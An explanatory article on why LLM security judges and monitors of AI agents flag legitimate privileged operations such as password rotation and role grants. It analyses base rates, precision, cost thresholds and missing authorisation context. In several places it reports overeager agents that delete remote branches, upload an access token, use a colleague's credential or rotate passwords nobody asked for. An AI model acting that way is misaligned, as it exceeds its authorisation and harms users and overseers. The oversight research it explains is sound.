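# Why LLM security judges raise false alarms on legitimate privileged operations

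## What security judges do and what counts as a false alarm

An LLM security judge is a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads an action on a computer system and decides whether it is harmful. The action may come from a person or from an AI agent, a program in which an LLM carries out a task by issuing its own commands. Companies use these judges because agents and networks produce far more activity than people can check. A judge can miss an attack, or it can raise a false alarm by flagging legitimate work. False alarms often occur when the work needs special permissions, such as changing access roles, deleting branches of shared code or administering servers.

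An administrator might ask an agent to rotate (replace) the password of a company's billing database because the old one has turned up in a public file. Anyone who finds it can log in until it is replaced. The agent has to create a new password, find every program that uses the old one, switch each of them over and then disable the old one. This involves reading stored secrets, connecting to a production server (one that real customers depend on) and overwriting a credential. A judge checks each command before it runs. It flags the command that changes the database password as a possible takeover and blocks it, even though the administrator asked for that change.

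The case is invented but ordinary. *Signed RL Environments* (2026) includes a very similar exercise for training agents, in which a billing service's key has leaked. An invoice exporter, a build pipeline, a cloud job and a start script all use the key, and the agent must move all four to a new key before revoking the old one.

### Where the judges work

The judge in the password case is a permission gate, which allows or blocks each tool call (an action an agent takes on a computer or service) before it runs. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has such a gate, called auto mode, in which a language model replaces most of the approval prompts that users would otherwise click through. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans run in auto mode from August 2026. When the gate blocks a call, the agent is told why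 and tries another approach. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* adds that after three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent stops and a person takes over. In the password case, a false alarm means a retry or an interruption for the administrator, and the leaked password keeps working in the meantime.

Other judges are monitors, which read a run (the whole sequence of tool calls an agent makes on one task) after it has finished. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Uber operates. Once an hour, software on employees' machines collects their agent sessions, including the user's requests, the agent's reasoning and the tool calls with their results. A quick first pass looks for suspicious signs, such as requests that touch credentials and changes of role or privilege, and sends anything doubtful to a slower second pass that can look up company policy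 and the tools' source code. The system handles more than 10,000 sessions a day. By design, the first pass would flag a legitimate password rotation. If the second pass flags it too, the false alarm comes after the rotation has happened and leads to an investigation of an employee's work.

The remaining use is in a security operations centre (SOC), the team that monitors and investigates an organisation's security alarms. There the judge reads alerts from other detection software and the log entries behind them. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) tests this arrangement in a simulated company. The model receives an alert, up to 25 of the underlying events and some information about the accounts and devices involved. It returns a verdict, a confidence and the events it relied on. In the password case, such a judge might see that an administrator's account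 opened a production session and changed a database credential, but not the message in which the administrator asked for the change.

### Privileged operations

A privileged operation is an action that needs more than ordinary permissions. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *privileged user* as one "authorized (and therefore, trusted)" to perform security-relevant functions that ordinary users may not. Everyday privileged operations include rotating a password, creating an account for a new employee, widening a colleague's access role, installing a security patch as administrator, deleting old branches from a shared code repository, and altering a table in a production database.

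Attackers do all of these things too. An intruder creates an account to get back in later, or expands the permissions of an account they already control. That makes the operations worth watching, but an organisation that forbade them could not hire staff, patch its servers or recover from a leaked password. The NIST requirement reproduced in CSF Tools' *03.01.07* is therefore limited to preventing non-privileged users from executing privileged functions and logging when those functions are executed.

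Leaving such work undone can let an attacker in. In one exercise in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), where attackers and defenders compete over a practice network, the defender failed to replace the default credentials of Wazuh, a security monitoring tool. The attacker logged in with them, searched the stored command logs, found in plain text a password that the defender had rotated, and went on to compromise the whole domain. A judge therefore also has some reason to be wary of rotations, since a careless one can leak the new secret. To prevent this, the exercise in *Signed RL Environments* forbids the agent to print the new key, type it or put it on a command line.

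### Measuring a yes-or-no judgment

A judge that answers yes or no can be right in two ways and wrong in two.

| What happened | The judge flags it | The judge lets it pass |
|---|---|---|
| A thief changes the database password | Correct alarm | Miss |
| The administrator's agent changes it on request | False alarm | Correct pass |

The usual measures all come from counting these four outcomes. Suppose a company has 200 password changes in a month, and thieves made 4 of them. The judge flags 3 of the thieves' changes and 6 of the 196 harmless ones.

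The base rate is the share of all cases that are harmful, here 4 of 200, or 2%. Recall is the share of harmful cases that the judge flags, 3 of 4. (Anthropic reports the remaining share, the dangerous actions that get through, as the false-negative rate.) The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that the judge flags, 6 of 196, or about 3%. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are harmful, 3 of 9, and it depends on both the judge and the base rate.

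Many judges produce a score and flag any case that scores above a threshold. If the administrator's rotation scores 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, a threshold of 0.5 flags it. A threshold of 0.7 lets it through, along with any theft that scores 0.65. Canale's SOC model applies its threshold to benign verdicts instead. It closes an alert when it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.7, and a stricter variant requires 0.9, among other conditions. Raising this threshold sends more alerts to people.

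The phrase "false-positive rate" often causes confusion because people also use it for the share of *alarms* that are false, which is one minus precision. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) divides by all the benign cases, as above. A SOC analyst interviewed for *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022), who put false positives at 99%, was dividing by the alarms. The two figures can differ widely. In the month of 200 password changes, the false-positive rate is about 3%, yet two thirds of the alarms are false.

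### Three things people call a false positive

Sometimes the detector misreads the activity. Another of Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees had a customer who sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also the command that deletes a database table, so every sale set off an alarm for SQL injection, an attack in which someone smuggles commands into a database. An LLM judge would make a similar mistake if it took a test database for the production one and blocked a rotation for that reason.

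In a benign trigger, by contrast, the detector describes the activity correctly, but the activity was legitimate. The term comes from an incident responder in the same interviews, who used it for alarms in which "the condition is perfectly matched" but the circumstances are legitimate. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, a study of a supercomputing centre's alerts by Yang, Chen and colleagues, adopts the distinction and reserves "false positive" for benign activity that a detector mistakes for an attack. Microsoft's labels for closing an incident also separate "Benign Positive, suspicious but expected" from "False Positive, incorrect alert logic". An answer on Microsoft's support forum, in the thread *i would like an explanation on sentinels case*, illustrates the benign label with a privileged operation in which someone elevates their access to deploy a legitimate change.

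The blocked password rotation is a benign trigger. The judge correctly classified the command as a change to a production credential, but it had no information that somebody had asked for the change. Better reading of commands would therefore prevent the furniture alarm but would do little to prevent this one.

In a variation of this case, the agent rotates the billing password as requested, notices that the reporting database also has an old password, and rotates that one too. It updates every program correctly and nothing breaks. Flagging the extra rotation is a false alarm if the test is harm, but correct if the test is authorisation, since nobody asked for the change.

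Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, apply the authorisation test in a strict form. They write A for the set of actions that a user's request authorises, explicitly or implicitly. In slightly simplified notation, an action *op* is overeager when

op ∉ A and (W(op) ≠ ∅ or R(op) ∩ S ≠ ∅),

where W(op) is whatever the action changes, R(op) is whatever it reads, and S is a list, fixed in advance, of sensitive places such as the folder that holds a user's login keys. Harm does not appear in the formula. The extra rotation lies outside A and changes something, so it counts, however well it went.

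Other researchers keep both tests and score them separately. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (Lim and Neo, 2026) uses a judge that gives one score from 1 to 10 for how far an agent exceeded its mandate and another for the consequences. A single score would be inadequate for one of the paper's scenarios, in which a user asks an agent to publish some code, the agent's own credential fails, and a colleague's valid credential is in a nearby file. An agent that uses the colleague's credential delivers the result the user wanted, but under someone else's identity. Anthropic similarly used separate scales when it re-graded finished Claude Code sessions with a model, one for the severity of harm and one for how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

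The authorisation test leaves open who decides what belongs in A. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), which deals with AI agents that employees run without approval, treats authorisation as a matter of identity and policy, not behaviour. Several people can set that policy at once. Under Anthropic's configuration guide for auto mode, a user's request authorises an action only if the request is specific. "Clean up the repo" does not cover a force-push, which overwrites shared history, while "force-push this branch" does. The organisation can write down which repositories, storage areas and internal domains it trusts. Until it does, Anthropic's defaults trust only the working folder and the repository's configured remote copies, so the gate blocks a push to another repository in the company's own code-hosting account. That block is correct under the default rules but is a false alarm to the developer,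 and the guide lists pushes to one's own repositories among the most common false positives. Individual developers can also add exceptions that override some of their organisation's block rules, so the same push may be forbidden for one employee and allowed for another.

Some actions cannot be labelled until someone has established whether they are permitted. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tests LLM monitors on 40 such actions. Each is legitimate if its authorisation has been verified, and a monitor should otherwise refuse or escalate it.

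The share of flags counted as correct also depends on the test. If nobody asked for 2 of the 6 harmless password changes that the judge flagged, then 3 of its 9 flags were right when only harm counts, and 5 of 9 were right when unauthorised changes count too. For the people who review the flags, it makes most sense to call a flag a false alarm only when the operation was both harmless and authorised. This definition includes misreadings and benign triggers but excludes the extra rotation, which the administrator would probably want to hear about.

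### An older problem

Intrusion detection systems, programs that search network traffic or a computer's records for signs of attack, had these difficulties before language models did. The 2004 paper *Alert Verification* sorted their alerts into successful attacks, failed attacks, and events mistaken for attacks. *Automated False Positive Filtering for esNetwork Alerts* (2022) repeats four causes of false alarms from earlier work by Pietraszek and Tanner: too little time to examine everything, detection rules that cannot determine whether an event is normal, dependence on the environment, and the rarity of attacks. A language model may well improve on the rules, but attacks remain rare, and the model still needs information about the environment. Administrators' work also caused many of the older systems' false alarms. *Hopper* (2021) describes a detector for intruders who move from machine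 to machine inside a company. One of its two detection methods raised 2,216 false alarms, 41.5% of which came from administrators running a script with elevated credentials to set up laptops for new owners.

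## How rare attacks make most alarms false

Suppose a company's administrators and agents carry out 100,000 privileged operations a day, 10 of them hostile. An LLM judge with 90% recall checks them all and flags 9 of the 10 hostile operations. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,990 harmless ones, or about 400. Only 9 of the roughly 409 alarms are real, so precision is 2.2%. With a false-positive rate of 8.5%, the judge would raise about 8,500 false alarms and precision would fall to 0.1%. The numbers of operations and attacks are invented, but Anthropic measured both false-positive rates in auto mode, 0.4% for the complete gate and 8.5% for its quick first stage alone.

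At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, the judge correctly classifies about 99.6% of harmless operations and 90% of hostile ones, yet 98% of its alarms are false because harmless operations far outnumber hostile ones. It raises about 400 false alarms on the 99,990 harmless operations and correctly flags 9 of the 10 hostile ones.

### The formula for precision

Bayes' theorem gives the general rule. Write b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-positive rate. Hostile operations that the judge flags make up a share b × r of all operations, and harmless operations that it flags make up a share (1 − b) × f. Precision is the hostile part of the total:

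precision = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

In the example, b is 0.0001, r is 0.9 and f is 0.004, which gives 0.00009 / (0.00009 + 0.0040), or 2.2%.

The same rule is easier to reason with as odds:

odds that a flagged operation is hostile = b / (1 − b) × r / f

Before the judge looks at an operation, the odds that it is hostile are about 1 to 10,000. A flag multiplies those odds by r/f, the ratio of recall to false-positive rate. Here that ratio is 225, which is strong evidence but raises the odds to only 1 to 44. For half of all flags to be correct, the ratio would have to be about 10,000. At 90% recall, that requires a false-positive rate of about 0.009%, or 9 false alarms a day.

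Better recall barely improves precision. A judge that caught all 10 hostile operations at the same 0.4% false-positive rate would have a precision of 2.4%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would nearly double precision, to 4.3%.

### Axelsson's argument

Stefan Axelsson applied this arithmetic to the detection software of the time in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). The base-rate fallacy is the habit of ignoring the base rate when estimating such probabilities by intuition. Axelsson gives the example of a medical test that is correct for 99% of sick people and 99% of healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill.

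The argument uses the example of a small computer installation with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write 1,000,000 audit records a day. Intruders make two attempts a day, each leaving traces in about ten records. Counting ten records as one event gives 100,000 events, two of them hostile. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At the same rate, 58% of the alarms would be real if it caught 70% of intrusions. At a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, the installation's one security officer would receive 100 false alarms a day, and at best 2% of all alarms would be real.

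Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests. Several detectors had false-positive rates ten to a thousand times too high, although the best entrant in an evaluation for DARPA, the US military's research agency, came close to the target. Erbacher (2022) revisited the argument two decades later in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that it still applied and that people in the field still had no clear idea how low the false alarm rate has to be.

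The numbers Axelsson put into Bayes' theorem are less certain than the theorem itself. He called the probabilities subjective and hoped that someone would measure them. The paper acknowledges that using ten records as the unit was a simplification. The target that roughly half of all alarms should be real came from research on operators of power stations, mills and ships, because nobody had run such experiments on security staff.

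### How rare harmful actions are

Axelsson had intruders and disloyal employees in mind. AI agents add a more common source of harm because they sometimes exceed their authority while trying to help. Anthropic tuned its gate to this overeager behaviour and to honest mistakes because it had seen both in its own tests. One agent deleted remote branches after misinterpreting an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster. If agents often do such things, the base rate is higher and more of the alarms are real. With recall at 90%, precision changes as follows.

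| Harmful operations per 100,000 | Precision at a 0.4% false-positive rate | Precision at 8.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 18% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 69% | 10% |
| 8,000 | 95% | 48% |

Some recent benchmarks use base rates near the bottom of this table. In *StepShield* (2026), 8.1% of the agent runs in the test set are rogue. The best LLM judge has a recall of 95.4% and a false-positive rate of 5.6%, which gives a precision of about 60%. At the example's base rate of 1 in 10,000, the same judge would have a precision of 0.17%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses a base rate of 8%, taken from the frequency of malicious user requests because no better figure was available. It counts a monitor as informative if the monitor has a recall of at least 75% and a precision of at least 70%. No tested model met both conditions. By the formula, a monitor with a recall of 75% could flag at most 2.8%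 of harmless cases and still reach 70% precision, so the standard is hard to meet even when harm is fairly common.

Rates of serious harm appear much lower in the few figures from real use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its internal coding agents' runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were deliberately testing the system, and no real conversation reached the highest level. Even if all 1,000 had been genuine, the rate would be at most 1 in 10,000 runs. The true rate could be higher because the monitor may have missed some cases, and lesser overreach may not have triggered a moderate alert.

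An LLM judge in a SOC reads alerts from older software, so its base rate is that software's precision. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large SOC in which about 0.01% of daily alerts, again 1 in 10,000, were linked to true attacks. The objection that agents often misbehave therefore has some force for a judge that should catch every unauthorised step, but a judge that looks for attacks or serious damage probably works at a base rate near the top of the table.

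Most tests hide the problem because they contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test cases. None of the evaluations varied that share. The paper then calculated what share of detectors' alarms would be correct, known as precision, if attackers hijacked 2% of runs. One of the detectors was AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. On the AgentDojo benchmark, AlignmentCheck flagged 90% of hijacked runs and 17.3% of harmless ones when run on an open Llama model, so its precision would be 9.6%. When run on Claude Sonnet 5.5, it flagged only 3.8% of the harmless runs, which would raise precision to 32%. On a second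 benchmark, however, the Claude version flagged 31.3% of harmless runs, and its precision would be only 5.4%.

### Why an average rate misleads

Those results for Claude use the same model and prompt, but the false-positive rate differs by a factor of eight because the benchmarks contain different harmless runs. A company's own traffic also mixes harmless operations that are not equally likely to alarm a judge, such as reading a file and changing an access role.

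Suppose there are 100,000 tool calls, made up of 95,000 routine calls, such as file reads and searches, and 5,000 privileged operations. The only hostile calls are 10 of the privileged operations. The judge again flags 0.4% of harmless calls across both groups.

| Harmless calls | Number | False alarms | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95,000 | 19 | 0.02% |
| Privileged | 4,990 | 381 | 7.6% |
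| All | 99,990 | 400 | 0.4% |

The average correctly predicts how many false alarms the reviewers get, but it understates the rate for an administrator, who will see the judge flag about one in 13 legitimate privileged operations. It is also misleading when applied to a different mixture of operations. The 100,000 operations at the start of this section were all privileged. If 0.4% is an average over mostly routine calls, and the rate for privileged ones is really 7.6%, the company would get about 7,600 false alarms a day, and precision would be 0.12%.

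Whether this applies to Anthropic's figure depends on its sample. In auto mode, fixed rules allow file reads, searches and edits inside the project folder without sending them to the judge. Anthropic describes the sample only as 10,000 actual tool calls by its employees. If it includes calls that bypassed the judge, the rate among calls that reached the judge must be higher than 0.4%.

Abbasi and colleagues measured the effect with a simple statistical detector. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% attack rate, its precision would be 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. With the benchmark's own mixture, it was 7.6%, or about 12 false alarms for each true one. They conclude that a precision figure means little without a description of the harmless runs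 used to calculate it.

### False alarms over a whole run

An agent may make hundreds of tool calls on one task, and each gives the judge another opportunity to raise a false alarm. If the judge flags a harmless call with probability p, it passes the call with probability 1 − p. If its decisions are independent, it passes n harmless calls in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false alarm in the run is therefore

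1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a judge wrongly flags 0.4% of legitimate calls and its errors are independent, a run of 200 legitimate calls has a 55% chance (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰) of raising at least one false alarm. For a run of 15 calls, the chance is 6%.

The calls in a run are probably not independent, because they share a user, a task and a set of servers. If a judge does not recognise a company's storage server as trusted, it may flag every call that uses that server. Suppose this happens in 1% of runs, and the judge flags 40% of the calls in those runs. The average rate is still 0.4%, but 99% of runs have no false alarms and the rest have about 80 each. Auto mode's limit on refusals would stop such a run long before the end. With 200 calls per run, an average rate of 0.4% could mean that anywhere from 0.4% to 80% of runs contain a false alarm, depending on how the alarms cluster.

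*AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for runs of about 15 calls and notes that real decisions need not be independent. Its results for guards (judges that check each call against a company's written policy) suggest that false alarms cluster in the same runs. The test runs averaged 3.3 calls. One guard wrongly flagged 2.4% of permitted calls. If those errors were independent, it would have flagged about 8% of harmless runs, but it flagged only 2.8%. Another guard, trained for the paper, wrongly flagged 5.3% of permitted calls and 12.5% of harmless runs, compared with about 16% if its errors were independent. The comparison is rough because the per-call rates also include permitted calls in runs that contained a violation.

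A company can also control the false-alarm rate per run without assuming independence. *E-valuator* (2025) does this for programs that score an agent's progress step by step. It takes the most alarming score from each of a set of past successful runs and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of these scores exceed it, with a margin for sampling error. With 1,000 past runs and a target of 5%, roughly 50 or fewer would exceed the threshold. Several false alarms in one run don't distort the rate, because each run counts once. The guarantee requires future runs to resemble the past ones, and a threshold high enough for long runs will let more attacks through.

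### Attacks that take several steps

Repeated checks also help the defender. An intruder who creates an account, widens its permissions and copies a database gives the judge three chances to catch them. If the judge has only a 50% chance of catching each step of a five-step attack, it still has a 97% chance of catching at least one, again assuming independence. A company could therefore raise the alarm threshold, accepting lower recall per step in exchange for fewer false alarms. Axelsson's choice to count records matters here because, as Axelsson concedes, someone using a stolen identity might leave traces in far more than ten of them.

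Reviewing an account only after it sets off several alarms can help even more. Suppose 2,000 accounts each perform 50 of the 100,000 operations, and the 10 hostile operations are two five-step attacks, each from a single account. At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, about 360 innocent accounts set off at least one alarm a day, about 35 set off two or more, and only about 2 set off three or more. Both attacks would almost certainly set off at least three. If reviewers examined only accounts with at least three alarms, about half of those accounts would be hostile, which would meet Axelsson's target without a better judge.

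This result also assumes that false alarms are independent. If the 400 false alarms came from 20 administrators doing bulk work, with 20 alarms each, the rule would flag 20 innocent accounts along with the 2 hostile ones. Administrators' work often produces such clusters. For example, a laptop set-up script caused many of Hopper's false alarms. The rule would also miss an attacker who needs only one or two steps.

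Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested a more careful version on eight sets of alerts from one company network and several simulated ones. Their method raises an alert's score when the same user or machine has set off many alerts in a short time, and also when those alerts are of different kinds. Variety matters because a misconfigured program tends to set off the same kind of alert repeatedly, while a multi-step attack is more likely to set off several kinds. The full method, which also uses an alert's severity, rarity and timing, ranked a randomly chosen true alert above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time on average, compared with 72% for severity alone.

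The reply about multiple steps therefore has considerable merit, because precision per operation can greatly understate how well a system performs per attack. But this kind of ranking score does not depend on the base rate, and a good ranking can still put many false alerts ahead of the few true ones. Abbasi and colleagues' simple detector had a ranking score of 88% but a precision of 7.6%.

### When a mostly false alarm is worth answering

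Axelsson's target of one half doesn't account for how much harm each kind of mistake does. People answer smoke alarms that are usually false because a missed fire does far more harm than an unnecessary check. Ulvila and Gaffney (2003), in *Evaluation of Intrusion Detection Systems*, object to fixed targets for this reason and choose the threshold by expected cost.

They let C be the cost of failing to respond to an intrusion divided by the cost of responding to a false alarm. The cost of a false alarm includes the reviewer's time and any disruption to users during the investigation. Ignoring an alarm has an expected cost of precision × C, and answering it has an expected cost of 1 − precision. Answering is therefore cheaper when

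precision > 1 / (1 + C)

If a miss costs 500 times as much as a needless check, an alarm is worth answering when the judge's precision is above 0.2%. In the example, the judge with a 0.4% false-positive rate is well above that threshold. If a needless check costs one unit, the judge's 400 false alarms cost 400 units a day and its one miss costs 500, for a total of 900. Ignoring all 10 attacks would cost 5,000. At a false-positive rate of 8.5%, the total would be about 9,000, and the company would do better without the judge. More generally, answering the alarms is worthwhile at the 0.4% rate if a miss costs more than about 44 needless checks, and at the 8.5% rate if it costs more than about 944.

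The threshold follows from the same comparison. When the company answers every alarm, the expected cost per operation, measured in needless checks, is

b × (1 − r) × C + (1 − b) × f

and the best threshold is the one that makes this smallest. Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, and is worthwhile as long as

increase in r / increase in f > (1 − b) / (b × C)

With the example's base rate and C at 500, the right-hand side is about 20, so each additional percentage point of false positives must raise recall by about 20 points to be worthwhile. Moving from the 0.4% rate to the 8.5% rate would not be worthwhile even if it made recall perfect, because catching the tenth attack would take about 8,100 more checks.

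Ulvila and Gaffney apply the rule to the DARPA evaluation, which simulated a day on an Air Force network with 43 intrusion attempts in 660,000 sessions. With C at 500, the best setting of one detector had a false-positive rate of 0.015% and a recall of 72%. About 24% of its alarms would be real, which is well below Axelsson's target, but answering them was still cheapest. For the same detector, ignoring every alarm became cheapest only when fewer than about 1 session in 15 million was an intrusion, and treating every session as an intrusion became cheapest above about 1 in 140.

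How low precision can acceptably be also depends on who handles the alarm. According to Anthropic, a false alarm in auto mode makes the agent retry once, so precision can be very low before the retries become too much of a burden. A check by a person takes more work, and some blocks cause damage of their own, as in the case of the leaked password. Axelsson also expected a security officer who saw mostly false alarms to start ignoring alarms, even with enough time to investigate them all. The cost rule leaves this out because it gives every check a fixed cost and assumes that the company has enough reviewers to do them all properly.

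## Why the command alone does not show whether it was authorised

A flag is strong evidence only if the judge's recall is far higher than its false-positive rate. That is hard to achieve for privileged operations, because attackers and administrators use the same commands. The difference is permission, which is often recorded outside the text the judge reads.

### Two identical role grants

Suppose a judge reads the command "grant role billing-admin to user mlopez" twice in one week. The first time, Lopez has just joined the finance team. Her manager has opened a change ticket (a recorded request to alter a system), and an administrator is carrying it out. The second time, an intruder who already controls Lopez's account has stolen the administrator's logged-in session and wants to reach the billing records. Both commands come from the administrator's account on the same machine and have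 the same effect. The ticket for the first command is in another system, which the judge cannot access.

The strength of the text as evidence is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(text | hostile) / P(text | harmless)

The likelihood ratio of a command's text is how often that text appears among hostile operations divided by how often it appears among harmless ones. Reading the text multiplies the odds of an attack by this ratio, just as a flag multiplies them by r/f, the judge's detection rate divided by its false alarm rate. If a particular privilege grant makes up 3 in every 1,000 hostile operations and 3 in every 1,000 harmless ones, the ratio is 1. If 1 in 10,000 operations is hostile, the chance that this grant is hostile therefore remains 1 in 10,000 after the judge reads it.

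The judge can then rely only on its prior. It can flag every such grant, which catches the intruder but also blocks the administrator, or it can pass every one. If it flagged 30% of them at random, its recall and false-positive rate would both be 30%.

In practice the ratio may differ from 1. If role grants make up ten times as large a share of intruders' operations as of administrators', the ratio is 10 and the chance that a grant is hostile rises to about 1 in 1,000. But it rises equally for both Lopez grants, so the judge still cannot tell them apart.

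Now suppose the judge can check for a matching ticket. Say 95% of harmless grants have one, and so do 2% of hostile grants, because an intruder occasionally takes advantage of an open request. A missing ticket has a likelihood ratio of 0.98/0.05, or about 20, and raises the odds of an attack from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 500. A matching ticket lowers them to about 1 in 475,000. A judge that flags only grants without tickets would catch 98% of hostile grants and raise false alarms on 5% of harmless ones. Most of its alarms would still be false, but it would raise far fewer than if it flagged every grant.

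### A limit that applies to every judge

The same reasoning limits the balanced accuracy that any judge can reach from a given text. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of harmless cases that the judge passes. Random guessing and flagging everything both score 1/2.

Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the texts that a judge reads in harmless cases, and P₁ the distribution in harmful cases. The total variation distance between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if harmless and harmful cases produce the same texts with the same probabilities, and 1 if no text occurs in both.

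A judge that answers yes or no in effect picks a set of texts, B, to flag. Its recall is P₁(B) and its false-positive rate is P₀(B), so

balanced accuracy = 1/2 + 1/2 × (P₁(B) − P₀(B)) ≤ 1/2 + 1/2 × TV

The best possible judge flags exactly those texts that are more likely in harmful cases than in legitimate ones. For the role grants, if the judge has no ticket information, the total variation distance (TV) is 0 and no judge can exceed 50% accuracy. With ticket information, TV is 0.98 − 0.05 = 0.93, and a judge that flags every grant without a ticket reaches the maximum possible accuracy of 96.5%.

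The inequality is a standard result in statistics. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, used it to measure how much of the available evidence LLM monitors use. In the experiment, a user of a service shared by several customers asks for a personal detail, such as a delivery address, and the assistant gives a value. The monitor must decide whether that value came from another customer's records. Xu first drew the right value and the leaked value at random from the same pool of four plausible ones, which makes TV 0. Xu then raised TV by replacing a chosen share of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood type given as a delivery address. If half of the leaked values are replaced, TV is 0.5 and the limit is 75%.

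Nine models scored at chance when TV was 0, which is the best that any monitor could do. When TV was 1 and every leak was a value of the wrong kind, they averaged only 60.9%, although a 20-line program scored 100%. The models therefore failed at TV = 0 because the evidence was missing, and at TV = 1 because they did not use it. When Xu added an instruction for seven of the models to check whether the value was of the right kind, their average at TV = 1 rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, which closed 61% of the gap to the limit. The instruction made no difference at TV = 0.

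Another of Xu's tests is closer to giving a judge the missing ticket. Six models given the user's true stored value averaged 68.2%. When Xu also told them to compare it with the value in the answer, all six scored 100%. Telling models to imagine a second run of the same request and compare the two left them at 50.4%. This suggests that a judge of role grants needs both the ticket and an instruction to check the grant against it, and that guessing the ticket's contents is not enough. Xu's task involves leaked data rather than permissions, and the models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, are old. Newer models may use the evidence better, but they still can't tell from the command alone whether it was authorised.

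### Living off the land

Human defenders have the same difficulty with intruders who "live off the land", using the administration tools already built into a system instead of bringing their own malicious software. CISA (2023), the US government's cybersecurity agency, and its partners warned that Chinese state-sponsored hackers were using built-in network administration tools to blend in with routine Windows activity. The Federal News Network commentary *Federal government organizations must double down efforts* (2026) still describes such attacks as hard to distinguish from legitimate administration and links them to a higher risk of false positives.

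The fullest official account is a joint guide that CISA (2024) published with nine other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, the UK and New Zealand. According to the guide, even organisations with mature defences struggle to separate this activity from legitimate work, partly because security staff often work apart from the IT teams they monitor and so do not know what normal privileged behaviour looks like. Default logs also often lack the detail needed to make the distinction. In addition, vulnerability scanners and programs running under service accounts frequently perform highly privileged actions that look suspicious, and these "drown analysts in log events" unless someone has categorised them.

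The guide also says that some organisations deal with the noise by exempting a tool altogether. For example, administrators regularly use PsExec, a program that runs commands on other Windows machines. CISA's red teams, which test networks by attacking them with permission, often find overly broad exceptions for it. Intruders use the same exceptions to move between machines undetected.

A language model could solve some of the guide's problems. For example, attackers can shorten "activate instance ntds", part of a command for copying Windows' store of account data, to "ac i ntds". A rule that looks for the longer phrase will miss the shorter one, while a language model can probably recognise both. But it will recognise them whether an attacker or an administrator types them.

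The guide's main advice is to record a baseline for each privileged account: which tools its owner uses, which commands they run, at what hours and on which machines. Departures from that baseline are evidence, so adding the baseline to what a judge reads should increase TV. The evidence is imperfect because an intruder who works office hours from the administrator's own machine may fit the baseline, while an administrator repairing a server at 3 a.m. may depart from it.

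### The facts that are missing

For the Lopez grant, at least five facts could decide whether the command was authorised, and none of them appears in it.

| Missing fact | The grant is authorised if | The grant is unauthorised if |
|---|---|---|
| Role of the person asking | They administer the billing system | They are a contractor with read-only access |
| Ticket | An approved ticket names Lopez and this role | The ticket is for a lesser role |
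| Ownership of the target | The billing system belongs to their team | It belongs to another team |
| Earlier approvals | The manager approved this grant | The manager approved a different grant last month |
| Environment | It is a test copy with invented invoices | It is the production system |

Information about the person asking can be missing from the model's input even when the surrounding software has it. *SudoBench* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) traced the code of four related open-source systems that connect AI agents to chat channels and tools. None passed the model a stable identifier for the sender or a list of what the sender was allowed to do. One kept such an identifier for its own use but dropped it before the message reached the model.

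Ownership is often unclear because people describe things instead of naming them. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although it could have belonged to someone else. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) sorts unclear instructions by whether they leave open the action, the target or the extent of the change.

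Sometimes even the target is missing from the command. A script may delete the folder a variable refers to, and if nothing in the conversation sets that variable, the judge cannot tell which folder the script will delete. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, auto mode blocks such a command until the user names the path or the agent writes it out in full.

Auto mode also blocks grants of access roles by default. A user can lift many of its blocks by approving the action in conversation. Like the original request, the approval must be specific, and it normally covers only one action. These rules make consent easier to recognise, but they also cause false alarms when an administrator gives a general instruction and means it to cover the action. Anthropic says repeated blocks usually happen because the judge lacks context about the user's infrastructure.

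### What Anthropic shows its judge

When Anthropic designed auto mode, it compared different versions of the record its judge could read. The version it chose includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but leaves out the agent's own text and the tool results.

The Lopez problem also appears in a working product. A judge that saw only the tool calls missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for. Without the users' messages, it had no evidence of permission, so it blocked actions when in doubt.

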